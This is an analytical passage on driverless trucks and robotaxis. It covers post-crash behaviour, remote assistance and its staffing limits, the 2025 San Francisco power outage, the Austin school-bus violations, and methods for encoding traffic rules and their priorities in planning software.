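After a roadside repair, someone has to decide whether the truck may continue. A human driver examines the damage, makes this decision and then rides in the truck. With a driverless truck, the repairer has seen the damage, staff at the operations centre have the sensor data, and the carrier wants its freight delivered. If the repairer says that the twin tyre "should be all right", a driver can ask how sure the repairer is and go slowly to the next workshop. A form with a box for "repaired" doesn't record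 that uncertainty. The company can solve much of this by giving one named person authority to release the truck and requiring that person to see the whole inspection.

### When pulling over does harm

All of these procedures treat a truck as safer once it has stopped out of the way of traffic. That is usually right, but on 2 October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

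The software did not recognize that the pedestrian was under the car. Cruise told the federal regulator that its system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Clearing the lane is sensible after most side impacts, because the other party is beside the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

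A human driver who saw a woman fall in front of the car and then lost sight of her would be alarmed and assume she was still there. The software treated the lack of a visible pedestrian as a clear path. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would stay where they were after certain crashes.

Staying put after a collision is not always the right response. Suppose that one collision in 500 leaves somebody under the vehicle, while one stop in 100 in a live lane leads to another serious crash. A company that had to choose a single response would choose pulling over, and would be right on average. But pulling over is the worst response for a trapped person, and the only way to know whether someone is trapped is to check under the vehicle.

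Checking for a person under the vehicle before it moves is harder with a truck than with a car. A motorcyclist can slide under the side of a trailer, where the tractor may have no camera, and an 80,000-pound truck might drag the rider without any noticeable resistance. A driver who felt a bump would get out and look before moving the truck. Without a driver, the company would need cameras and lights along the underside of every trailer it pulls, or the truck would have to wait in its lane until somebody arrived.

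A burning tyre can also make the usual stopping place unsafe. In a dry summer, a hot wheel can ignite the grass beside a Texas highway, so a driver who saw flames would try to reach bare ground and might then unhitch the tractor and pull it clear. A driverless truck that detected only a loss of pressure in one tyre would park beside the grass.

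## Can a person at a remote desk supply the missing judgement?

When neither a fixed limit nor a map settles what a truck should do next, the developer can refer the decision to a person at an operations centre. Aurora (2026) told US senator Edward Markey that its trucks send a request in situations that "would benefit from a human's judgment", such as an unusual road closure. Markey had written to seven developers of automated vehicles that February to ask what their remote workers do. The companies answered some of his questions and avoided others. Two months before his letter, hundreds of Waymo's cars needed answers from remote workers on the same evening because of a power cut in San Francisco.

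### From request to answer

An exchange begins when the ADS meets something ambiguous. Waymo's software looks for a free agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. After each answer, the agent returns to a common pool, and agents don't watch particular cars between requests. Motional's reply to Markey describes a similar sequence for its robotaxis. The car stops safely, then sends the agent a view of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area.

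Motional's agents see what the car's outside cameras and sensors pick up. Agents at Zoox, another robotaxi company, also see what the ADS intends to do. Some questions need only a yes or no. For harder ones, Waymo's agents can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, according to the company's 2024 account of its system, quoted in The Autopian.

The ADS then compares the suggested path with what its sensors detect, and it can wait or refuse. In one example Waymo gave Markey, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo also says the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

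A Waymo car that asks remote staff for help gets an answer within seconds on average. That is quick for a car stopped at a junction, but a truck at 65 mph covers about 290 metres in ten seconds. On a highway, the ADS must either ask for help well before the truck reaches an obstacle or stop somewhere and wait for the answer.

### Why delay matters more in remote driving

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle. Aurora's system doesn't allow it. Tesla lets staff drive a stranded robotaxi as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 staff had used it only in training.

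Video takes time to reach a remote driver, and the driver's commands take time to reach the truck. Suppose each delay is 250 milliseconds, the median one-way delay Waymo reports for its agents abroad, who only give advice. In the combined half-second, the truck travels about 14.5 metres at 65 mph, or just over two metres at 10 mph, not counting the driver's reaction time.

The same half-second matters much less in remote assistance because the ADS keeps monitoring the road and braking on its own. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites 2019 research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The report found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

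If a remotely driven truck loses its signal completely, it has no driver, so an ADS or some other automatic system has to stop it. A truck that relies on remote advice still has its ADS. Aurora says its truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no specialist answered. That protects the traffic but doesn't resolve whatever prompted the request, and the truck may sit there until the connection returns. Markey's report points out that the companies' assurances depend on the vehicle being able to find a safe stopping place without advice, which may be what it needs help with.

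### Who works at the desk

Aurora's specialists work in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh. They need an ordinary driver's licence, a clean record and at least five years' driving history, and some are former test drivers with commercial licences. Their training includes coursework, shadowing and supervised practice. Waymo trains agents for each type of request separately and recertifies them every six months. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and calls from the police.

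| Company | Where assistants work | Length of shift | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | About 9 hours | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Tesla | Texas, California | About 7.5 working hours | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | Not given | 300 ms to the desk, 80 ms back |

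Kodiak is missing from the table because Markey did not write to it.

Waymo told Markey that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Some of those cars are parked or charging, so each agent covers fewer active cars than that. Aurora gave no figure. A ratio means little unless we know how often the vehicles request help, which none of the seven companies would disclose. An agent who could easily look after 43 cars that each send one request a day could not keep up if each sent one every few minutes.

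Motional came closest to an answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its software has improved at getting round obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. It could usually do this unaided, but it sometimes requested confirmation that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited until a remote agent replied. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, when it had far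 fewer cars.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars crossed dark junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some of them because its own depots had lost power. Around 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume, agents fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It doesn't explain in the filing why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun set at about that time.

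SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, but only 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so SFCTA seems to have counted stops as cars. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at one, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

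More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the rest by hand, which SFCTA says happened at least 63 times. Even a few cars in the wrong place can do a lot of harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

The city also struggled to reach anybody at Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that her staff had called the company's emergency line 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Nobody at the hearing appears to have disputed the 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself. Carroll also said that city crews had moved many of the stalled cars. Waymo mentions only two cars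 moved by first responders in its filing, and SFCTA says at least two, so "many" may be an exaggeration.

Mobile networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A power cut can therefore increase the number of questions remote staff have to answer while making it harder to send the answers.

Fortune (2025) reported that Koopman blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. His view is supported by the history of the confirmation checks, a precaution that suited a small fleet but stayed in place as the fleet grew. But the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, because managers had too few people to answer the checks and engineers had written software that kept a car waiting at a junction until somebody did.

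### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a whole region as without power. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars in such a region need not contact an agent at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gave the people who answer its emergency line more training. It would not tell the hearing when it would have more capacity to respond.

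One person can now make a single decision for hundreds of cars that previously each needed a separate answer. The risk is that some junctions differ from the rest, as in December, when police were directing traffic by hand at some of the dark ones. Unless the software recognises the officers reliably, the new instruction removes a check at the junctions that most need one.

Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each vehicle separately. An assistant may correctly tell one car to go forward, but the car can't move if the next one is in its way.

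### How one event overloads the desk

The average number of busy assistants is the number of vehicles, multiplied by how many requests each sends per minute and by how many minutes each request takes. Assume that a company has 1,500 vehicles on the road. On a normal day each sends one request every five hours, and an assistant spends a minute on it:

1,500 × (1/300) × 1 = 5 assistants

Then something happens that affects the whole fleet. Each vehicle now needs help every ten minutes, and each request takes two minutes because the scene is confusing:

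1,500 × (1/10) × 2 = 300 assistants

The workload has risen 60-fold, although each request takes only twice as long.

If the company has 70 assistants on duty, they can handle 35 requests a minute, so each of the 1,500 vehicles gets help about every 43 minutes. In that time it drives for eight minutes, gets help for two and waits for 33. At any moment, about 1,150 vehicles are standing still. These values are assumed, and the San Francisco figures were different, but they show how a desk that looks generously staffed on most days can fail within minutes.

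A storm could do the same to a freight corridor. Say a company has 60 trucks on one interstate and three specialists on duty when freezing rain begins. A specialist needs ten minutes to find each truck a place to park. Together the three can handle 18 trucks an hour, so the last truck waits more than three hours. They could instead direct all 60 trucks at once to take the next exit, but several might then arrive at the same small truck stop, and a truck already at the top of an icy ramp might be better off staying on the highway.

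Keeping hundreds of people ready for the rare day when many trucks need help at once would cost more than most companies would pay. Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of robotaxis available when necessary. A trucking company can also hold trucks in the yard, but that doesn't help the trucks already on the road.

### What the assistant can judge

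On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash.

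Markey's report uses the incident to cast doubt on the companies' claim that an ADS ignores dangerous advice. The criticism is fair, though it applies less to advice about a visibly blocked path than to answers to questions the ADS can't settle itself. An ADS can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist. It had requested help with the bus because it was unsure what the signals meant, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. The report also raises the question of whether the agent had an American licence. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff abroad doesn't explain the mistake.

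The agent had little room for judgement, because the question was factual and engineers had already decided what the car would do after a "no". Suppose a truck approaches the woman waving beside the ditch and sends the question "is the lane clear?" An assistant could truthfully answer yes, and the truck would drive past her. To exercise moral judgement, the assistant would need to be able to do more than answer the question, such as stop the truck or send for help. If the ADS had classed her as a signpost, it would not send a request.

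Assistants sometimes have more freedom than this. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to a separate NTSB account. The child had already walked clear and had minor injuries. In 2023, Cruise's software had badly misjudged when to move a car after a collision.

In bad weather, a remote specialist often can't see any more than the truck can. Fog that hides a stopped car from the cameras also hides it from the person watching the video, and a specialist in Pittsburgh can't feel the steering go light on a truck in Texas. Aurora compares its specialists with the dispatchers who advise human drivers, but those drivers can also judge by what they feel. Alphonse Maddin rejected what TransAm's staff told him by phone because he could feel what the cold was doing to him, whereas an ADS can reject advice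 only if the danger shows up in its data.

Remote agents also have little time to decide, whereas a trucker wondering whether to cross a mountain pass can take a break to think it over. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and speed, and Motional also records how long it takes to resolve a request. Speed matters when a car is blocking a junction, but an agent under pressure to finish may not stop to ask a supervisor.

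### Who answers for a bad answer

Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported none. Aurora repeated that its specialists only give advice and that the ADS stays in control. That doesn't answer the question, because advice can still contribute to a crash, as when a passenger wrongly tells a driver that a junction is clear.

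If a remote assistant's answer leads to harm, the assistant can say that the ADS made the final decision, while the company can say that the ADS relied on the assistant's answer. The engineer who wrote the prompt may also have left out the most important fact. A court may still hold a company liable, but that wouldn't establish which person should have acted differently. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This gives assistants a strong incentive to be careful, but they have the least influence over how the question is worded.

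Recordings make it easier to trace a mistake. Aurora records each session under the specialist's user name, and its safety staff must analyse any crash during a session. They could find out what the specialist saw and how long the answer took, which is more than an investigator usually learns about a lone driver's decision. Outsiders can't see those recordings. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was working on a bill that would set standards for assistants' qualifications and for delay, and require companies to report on their use of remote assistance.

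### A specialist and a tired driver

A specialist at a remote desk may still decide better than the driver they replace. A trucker near the end of a shift is tired and often knows only what is visible through the windscreen. The specialist can see the weather radar, road closures and reports from every other truck on the route, and can ask a colleague. If four trucks have recorded wheel slip on the same bridge, the specialist could send the fifth a warning before it gets there.

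Whether the specialist is rested depends on the company. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, though only three or four days a week, with breaks away from their desks. They must complete fatigue training, and Aurora says it doesn't punish anybody who reports being tired. May Mobility's shifts are much shorter, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Specialists work less continuously than drivers, but long quiet periods are also tiring, and the hardest requests may come at four in the morning.

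Fleet-wide information helps only if the specialist has time to use it. Waymo's agents handle one request at a time and then move on to another vehicle, so someone else has to watch for wider patterns. If a truck is still two hours from a closed pass, a specialist has time to compare the forecast with the available parking and choose well. But when a truck has just stopped in a whiteout and 59 others are waiting for help, a tired driver in the cab might make a better decision, or at least a faster one.

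## Can traffic rules and their exceptions be written into software?

Remote staff may be busy or out of contact when a truck needs help, so the software on board has to handle most situations alone. Engineers must turn traffic rules into statements that a computer can check many times a second. They must also decide what the truck does when it can't obey every rule, such as when a broken-down van blocks its lane and passing it would mean crossing a solid center line.

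### Turning a rule into a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about events over time. Engineers build formulas from operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", together with "and", "or", "not" and "if". The Texas rule on school buses translates quite well. When a bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, drivers approaching from either direction must stop. They may not go on until the bus moves off, its driver signals them to proceed or the lights go out. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

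always [ if the bus has stopped with its lights flashing, then (do not pass) until (the bus moves, or its driver signals, or the lights go out) ]

Drivers on the opposite side of a divided highway don't have to stop for a stopped school bus, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Engineers can write that exception as one more condition in the rule. The automated driving system (ADS) still has to determine whether a median divides the road, and whether the bus driver is waving the truck on or greeting a parent.

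The simplest temporal logic, linear temporal logic, covers the order of events but not their duration. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so it can express a rule that a truck must indicate for at least three seconds before changing lanes. Signal temporal logic works with continuous measurements such as speed and distance. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), one advantage of such logics is that they can measure how well a vehicle complies, a quantity called robustness. If the speed limit is 65 mph and a truck's top speed on a trip was 70, its robustness is 65 − 70 = −5. The robustness is the same whether the truck drove at 70 mph for a second or an hour. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a measure that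 combines the size of a violation with its duration.

Before 2025, researchers had translated parts of the German traffic code and of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, into machine-readable form. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll wrote a set of rules for dual carriageways and tested it on recorded traffic. *TR2MTL* (2024) describes a system that translates traffic rules with a large language model.

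Esterle and his co-authors called traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". Henry Prakken, a specialist in artificial intelligence and law, used Dutch law as a case study in *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017). The paper covers exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms, changes in the law and the need for common-sense knowledge. Dutch law has a general ban on endangering or hindering other traffic. A computer can check whether a truck crossed a line, but to check whether the truck "hindered" anybody, it needs a definition of hindrance in metres and seconds. The American duty of "extreme caution" in bad weather raises the same difficulty. Such a definition turns the standard into a rule, with the same weaknesses as a fixed weather limit.

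Exceptions to traffic rules also need definitions. Many American states let drivers cross the centre line to get round an obstruction. A fallen tree is an obstruction, but a farm tractor doing 10 mph may not be. A van whose driver has stopped to make a phone call is harder still to classify.

Even recent research software leaves much of the work of encoding traffic rules undone. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) presents a planner and a catalogue of 25 rules. Two of them, on turn signals and lane choice, are placeholders that a vehicle can never violate. The planner judges whether the vehicle yields to other traffic by a rule of thumb based on proximity and speed. The yielding rule has the same priority level as the limits on jerk and sideways acceleration, which mainly concern comfort. Another rule requires the vehicle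 to stay within 2.4 metres of the path in a recorded drive, which measures how closely it imitates that drive rather than whether it drives legally. Gaps like these are normal in a prototype, but they make a claim that a planner "obeys 25 traffic rules" hard to interpret without knowing what each rule measures.

### Putting a price on a broken rule

Suppose a truck has stopped behind the van on the two-lane road, and its software treats crossing the solid line as a violation. The truck can wait, cross the line or squeeze past on the shoulder. Waiting is the most dangerous choice here because another vehicle could hit the truck from behind. The risks in the table are assumed.

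| Option | Collision risk | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 4 in a million | 0 |
| Cross the solid line | 1 in a million | 1 |
| Use the shoulder | 3 in a million | 1 |

One way to choose is to add everything up. The planner gives each option a cost and takes the cheapest:

cost = collision risk + w × rules broken

Here w is the penalty for breaking one rule, in millionths of a collision. Waiting has a total penalty of 4, crossing has 1 + w and taking the shoulder has 3 + w. The truck crosses if w is less than 3 and waits if w is more than 3. It never takes the shoulder, because that breaks as many rules as crossing and is more dangerous. An engineer who sets w at 4 has accepted three extra collisions in every million such encounters to keep the truck in its lane, perhaps without having considered the case of a broken-down van.

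Sarah Thornton, Selina Pan, Stephen Erlien and Christian Gerdes connected this kind of calculation to moral philosophy in *Incorporating ethical considerations into automated vehicle control* (2017). Engineers can give a planner costs, which it weighs against each other, or constraints, which it must satisfy. Thornton and her colleagues compared costs to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, and constraints to deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the results. A truck that treats the solid line as an absolute constraint will not cross it even to avoid a crash, while one that treats the line as a cost will cross whenever the gain is large enough.

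Halder and colleagues object that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and take a lot of tuning. A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. For example, the truck might be able to pass the van with only its left wheels over the line, which counts as half a violation and carries a risk of 3 in a million. The weighted sum for this option is 3 + w/2. That is lower than the sum for waiting only if w is below 2, and lower than the sum for crossing fully only if w is above 4, so the truck would never choose it, whatever the value of w.

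### Ranking rules instead of pricing them

Engineers could avoid weights by writing an exception for every possible conflict, such as allowing a vehicle to enter a bicycle lane to avoid a crash. But 25 rules form 300 pairs that might conflict and more than 33 million possible combinations, all of which a single ranking covers. When a vehicle can't obey every rule, a minimum-violation planner looks for the path that violates the most important rules least, and uses less important ones only to break ties.

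The rulebook, a more flexible kind of ranking, comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving car company that later became part of Motional. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines each rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome obeys the rule and grows with the violation. The rules are ordered by priority, but engineers can leave some of them unranked relative to each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

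In the case of the van, suppose engineers haven't yet ranked collision risk against lane rules. Crossing is better than using the shoulder, because it carries less risk and breaks the same number of rules. Crossing and waiting can't be ranked, because crossing is better on risk and waiting is better on lane rules. The rulebook therefore eliminates the shoulder, but somebody still has to decide whether risk or lane rules come first. If risk comes first, the truck crosses, because crossing has the lowest risk, at 1 in a million. If lane rules come first, it waits, because waiting breaks none.

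nuTonomy tried a similar choice on an experimental Renault Zoe that met a stationary vehicle. When the rule on clearance outranked the rule on lane keeping, the system planned a path across the lane boundary, which left plenty of room. With the two rules reversed, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed. Being blocked ranked above both rules, so in neither case did the car simply wait.

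Censi and colleagues also proved that engineers can refine a rulebook without reversing any preference it already contains. They can rank two unranked rules, merge two rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom. Adding a rule higher up can overturn earlier decisions. This matters because rulebooks grow. The company's software used about 15 rules in 2019, and the company estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against frightening farm animals.

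The 2019 version compares outcomes as though they were known, but on the road it is uncertain whether the van is about to move or a car is about to come round the bend. Two successors, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), extend the method to uncertain outcomes. Both retain the partial order and treat weighted sums and complete rankings as special cases of it. They therefore make it easier to state a moral priority precisely, but they don't determine what that priority should be.

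### Small risks and long waits

If a strict ranking puts risk first, even the smallest difference in risk overrides every lower rule. The truck would cross a solid line to reduce its risk from 1.1 to 1.0 in a million, although no planner can estimate risks that finely. To avoid this, engineers could tell the planner to treat every risk below 5 in a million as zero and then apply the lane rules. All three options would then count as safe, and the truck would wait, because only waiting breaks no rule.

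The truck also keeps waiting for as long as the van stays there. Suppose the 4 in a million is the risk of waiting another five minutes. Each time the planner checks, the risk is still 4 in a million, which is below the threshold, so the truck stays put. After an hour, it has run a total risk of about 48 in a million to avoid a manoeuvre with a risk of 1 in a million. Engineers could make the planner add up the risk over time or count a long blockage as a violation, but they would then have to decide how long the truck should wait.

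The choice is also sensitive to the threshold.

| What the planner does | What the truck does |
|---|---|
| Ranks risk first | Crosses the line |
| Ranks lane rules first | Waits |
| Ignores risks below 5 in a million, then applies lane rules | Waits |
| Ignores risks below 3.5 in a million, then applies lane rules | Crosses or uses the shoulder |
| Ignores risks below 2 in a million, then applies lane rules | Crosses the line |

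With a threshold of 3.5, crossing ties with using the shoulder, so a lower-ranked rule on travel time could send the truck along the shoulder at three times the risk of crossing. The van, the road and the estimates are the same in every row. The outcomes differ because of how much danger to other people someone was willing to accept for the sake of a traffic rule, which is a moral decision even if it appears in the code as a number.

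A threshold can also enter the software unintentionally. Halder and colleagues turn a ranking into a single number so that a standard optimiser can search for the best path. They round each violation to a whole number and give the more important rules the leading digits. If the first digit counts risk in steps of one in a million and the second counts rules broken, waiting scores 40, the shoulder 31 and crossing 11, so the planner chooses crossing, which has the lowest score. If the steps are 5 in a million and the planner rounds down, waiting scores 00 and the other two 01, so it chooses waiting. An engineer who makes the steps coarser to speed up the calculation may therefore change what the truck does behind the van.

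Censi and colleagues' main example also involves a broken-down vehicle. They rank five possible paths and put the one that causes a collision last. They prefer a path that passes the vehicle and returns to its lane over one that makes more progress but stays out of its lane. Most drivers would agree with that order. There is less agreement on how risk compares with lane rules. Censi and colleagues argue that the public and regulators, not engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

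### Who bears the risk

So far the example has treated all collision risk as equal, whoever is in danger. Waiting mainly endangers people coming up behind the truck, while crossing the line endangers people coming the other way.

In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp present a planner that weighs the risk each possible path poses to road users. For each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would probably cause. It then evaluates each path by five principles: minimise the total risk, give priority to the person worst off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and keep every risk below a maximum. They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

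These principles often conflict. Suppose a repairer is kneeling beside the van while a car approaches in the other lane. If the truck passes close to the van, the repairer's risk is 5 units and the car driver's is 1. If the truck swings wide, the repairer's risk falls to 3 and the driver's rises to 4. The close pass has the lower total, 6 against 7, but the wide one shares the risk more equally and is better for whoever is worst off, whose risk is 4 instead of 5. Responsibility could count either way, since the repairer chose to work on the road but may have had no alternative. The planner combines the principles using weights, which the developers still have to choose. But a critic can see from these settings how much the developers cared about the repairer, which is impossible if the planner uses only the total.

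### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of mathematical rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that no vehicle can guarantee that nobody will hit it, so they aim for one that never causes a crash. They formalise five common-sense rules. A vehicle must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others haven't given it. It must be careful where it can't see far, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

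For a vehicle following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)²/2b − v₂²/2B

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear vehicle, v₂ the speed of the front one and t the rear vehicle's response time. The rear vehicle may accelerate by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b. The front vehicle brakes by at most B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear vehicle needs to stop if it is still speeding up when the trouble starts, and the last is the distance the front vehicle travels while it brakes.

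Suppose a loaded truck is following a car, both at 65 mph (29 metres per second). The truck has a response time (t) of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 0.5 m/s² (a) during that time, and then brakes at 3.5 m/s² or more (b). If the car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the truck must stay about 84 metres back. When the gap falls below that, RSS requires the truck to brake after its response time until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a vehicle which always does this will never hit the one in front. No collision can occur while the gap is safe, and whenever it becomes unsafe, the required braking either restores it or stops the vehicle in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof for this type of driving in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

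The proof holds only if its assumptions are correct. If the road is wetter than the ADS has estimated and the truck can brake at only 2.9 m/s², it needs a gap of about 110 metres rather than 84. Choosing B also involves a compromise. If engineers assume that cars brake at no more than 5 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 53 metres, but a car that brakes harder could cause a crash. If they allow for a car that stops instantly, the gap grows to about 137 metres. On a busy interstate, other drivers would keep moving into a space that large, and the truck would have to slow down each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

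RSS is of little use to the truck behind the van. A stopped truck can obey the following-distance rule indefinitely by staying where it is. If a car then hits it from behind, the car is normally at fault under the rules, so a truck that causes no crashes as RSS defines them may still choose the riskiest option.

In another experiment with the Renault, nuTonomy's engineers made the planner respond as if two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one of them driving towards the car in the car's lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse than others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on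 the wrong side. According to Censi and colleagues, this ranking captures the idea behind RSS. It protects a driver who has done nothing wrong, but it can make the impact faster.

### The school buses of Austin

The rule on stopped school buses is about as clear as a traffic rule can be, yet Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke it in Austin, Texas. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the city's school district, Austin ISD, lists 19 cases between the start of the school year and 20 November, about 1.5 a week. Five of them happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated its software. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during the hours when children travel to and from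 school.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault that led it to recall 3,067 vehicles. The software was designed to stop for school buses, but also to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. In some cases, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, because the automated driving system had calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

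Waymo's engineers therefore needed to rank the school-bus rule above courtesy, as the remedy did, rather than find a better formula for the rule. The earlier ranking had not caused trouble until a release of 20 August changed how the ADS predicted the behaviour of other road users. The courtesy feature was already in the software, but after the release the ADS began to conclude that it was obstructing buses. Censi and colleagues' proof about safe changes to a rulebook would not have revealed this problem, because it covers changes to the rules and their order, not to the predictions that the rules take as input.

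The fix came too late to prevent many of the violations. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault occurred on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last of the 19 violations on the district's videos occurred on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The five late cases may therefore have involved cars still running the old software. If so, Waymo's assurance was premature, but those cases would not prove that the fix had failed.

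Later cases are stronger evidence against the fix. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026, and that its spokesperson said they had continued after the recall. At least one had a different cause. In the January case that the NTSB described, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. Even a perfect ranking doesn't help if the ADS doesn't know that the rule applies.

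Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport department, described the problem differently in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, saying that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some had not even stopped first. A car that stopped and then drove on out of courtesy would look the same in footage from the bus's camera as one that had mistaken the stop arm for a stop sign, but a car that never slowed down doesn't fit Waymo's explanation.

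In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Since 19 of Austin's 23 incidents happened before then, the review must include other cases. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The lack of citations is fairly good evidence of progress in Austin, where cameras on the buses record violations.

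Waymo also claimed that its November update made its cars better than human drivers at school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers set a low standard, since Hafezizadeh put the district's total at a little over 7,000 illegal passes, apparently per year, or about 190 a week over a 36-week school year. Before the update, Waymo's cars made 1.5 of these a week, or about one in 130. They were therefore worse than average unless they also made up at least one in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, which seems unlikely for one taxi fleet in a city of about a million people. Waymo's rate in Austin fell after the update, but nobody outside the company can check the claim without a count of how many stopped buses its cars met.

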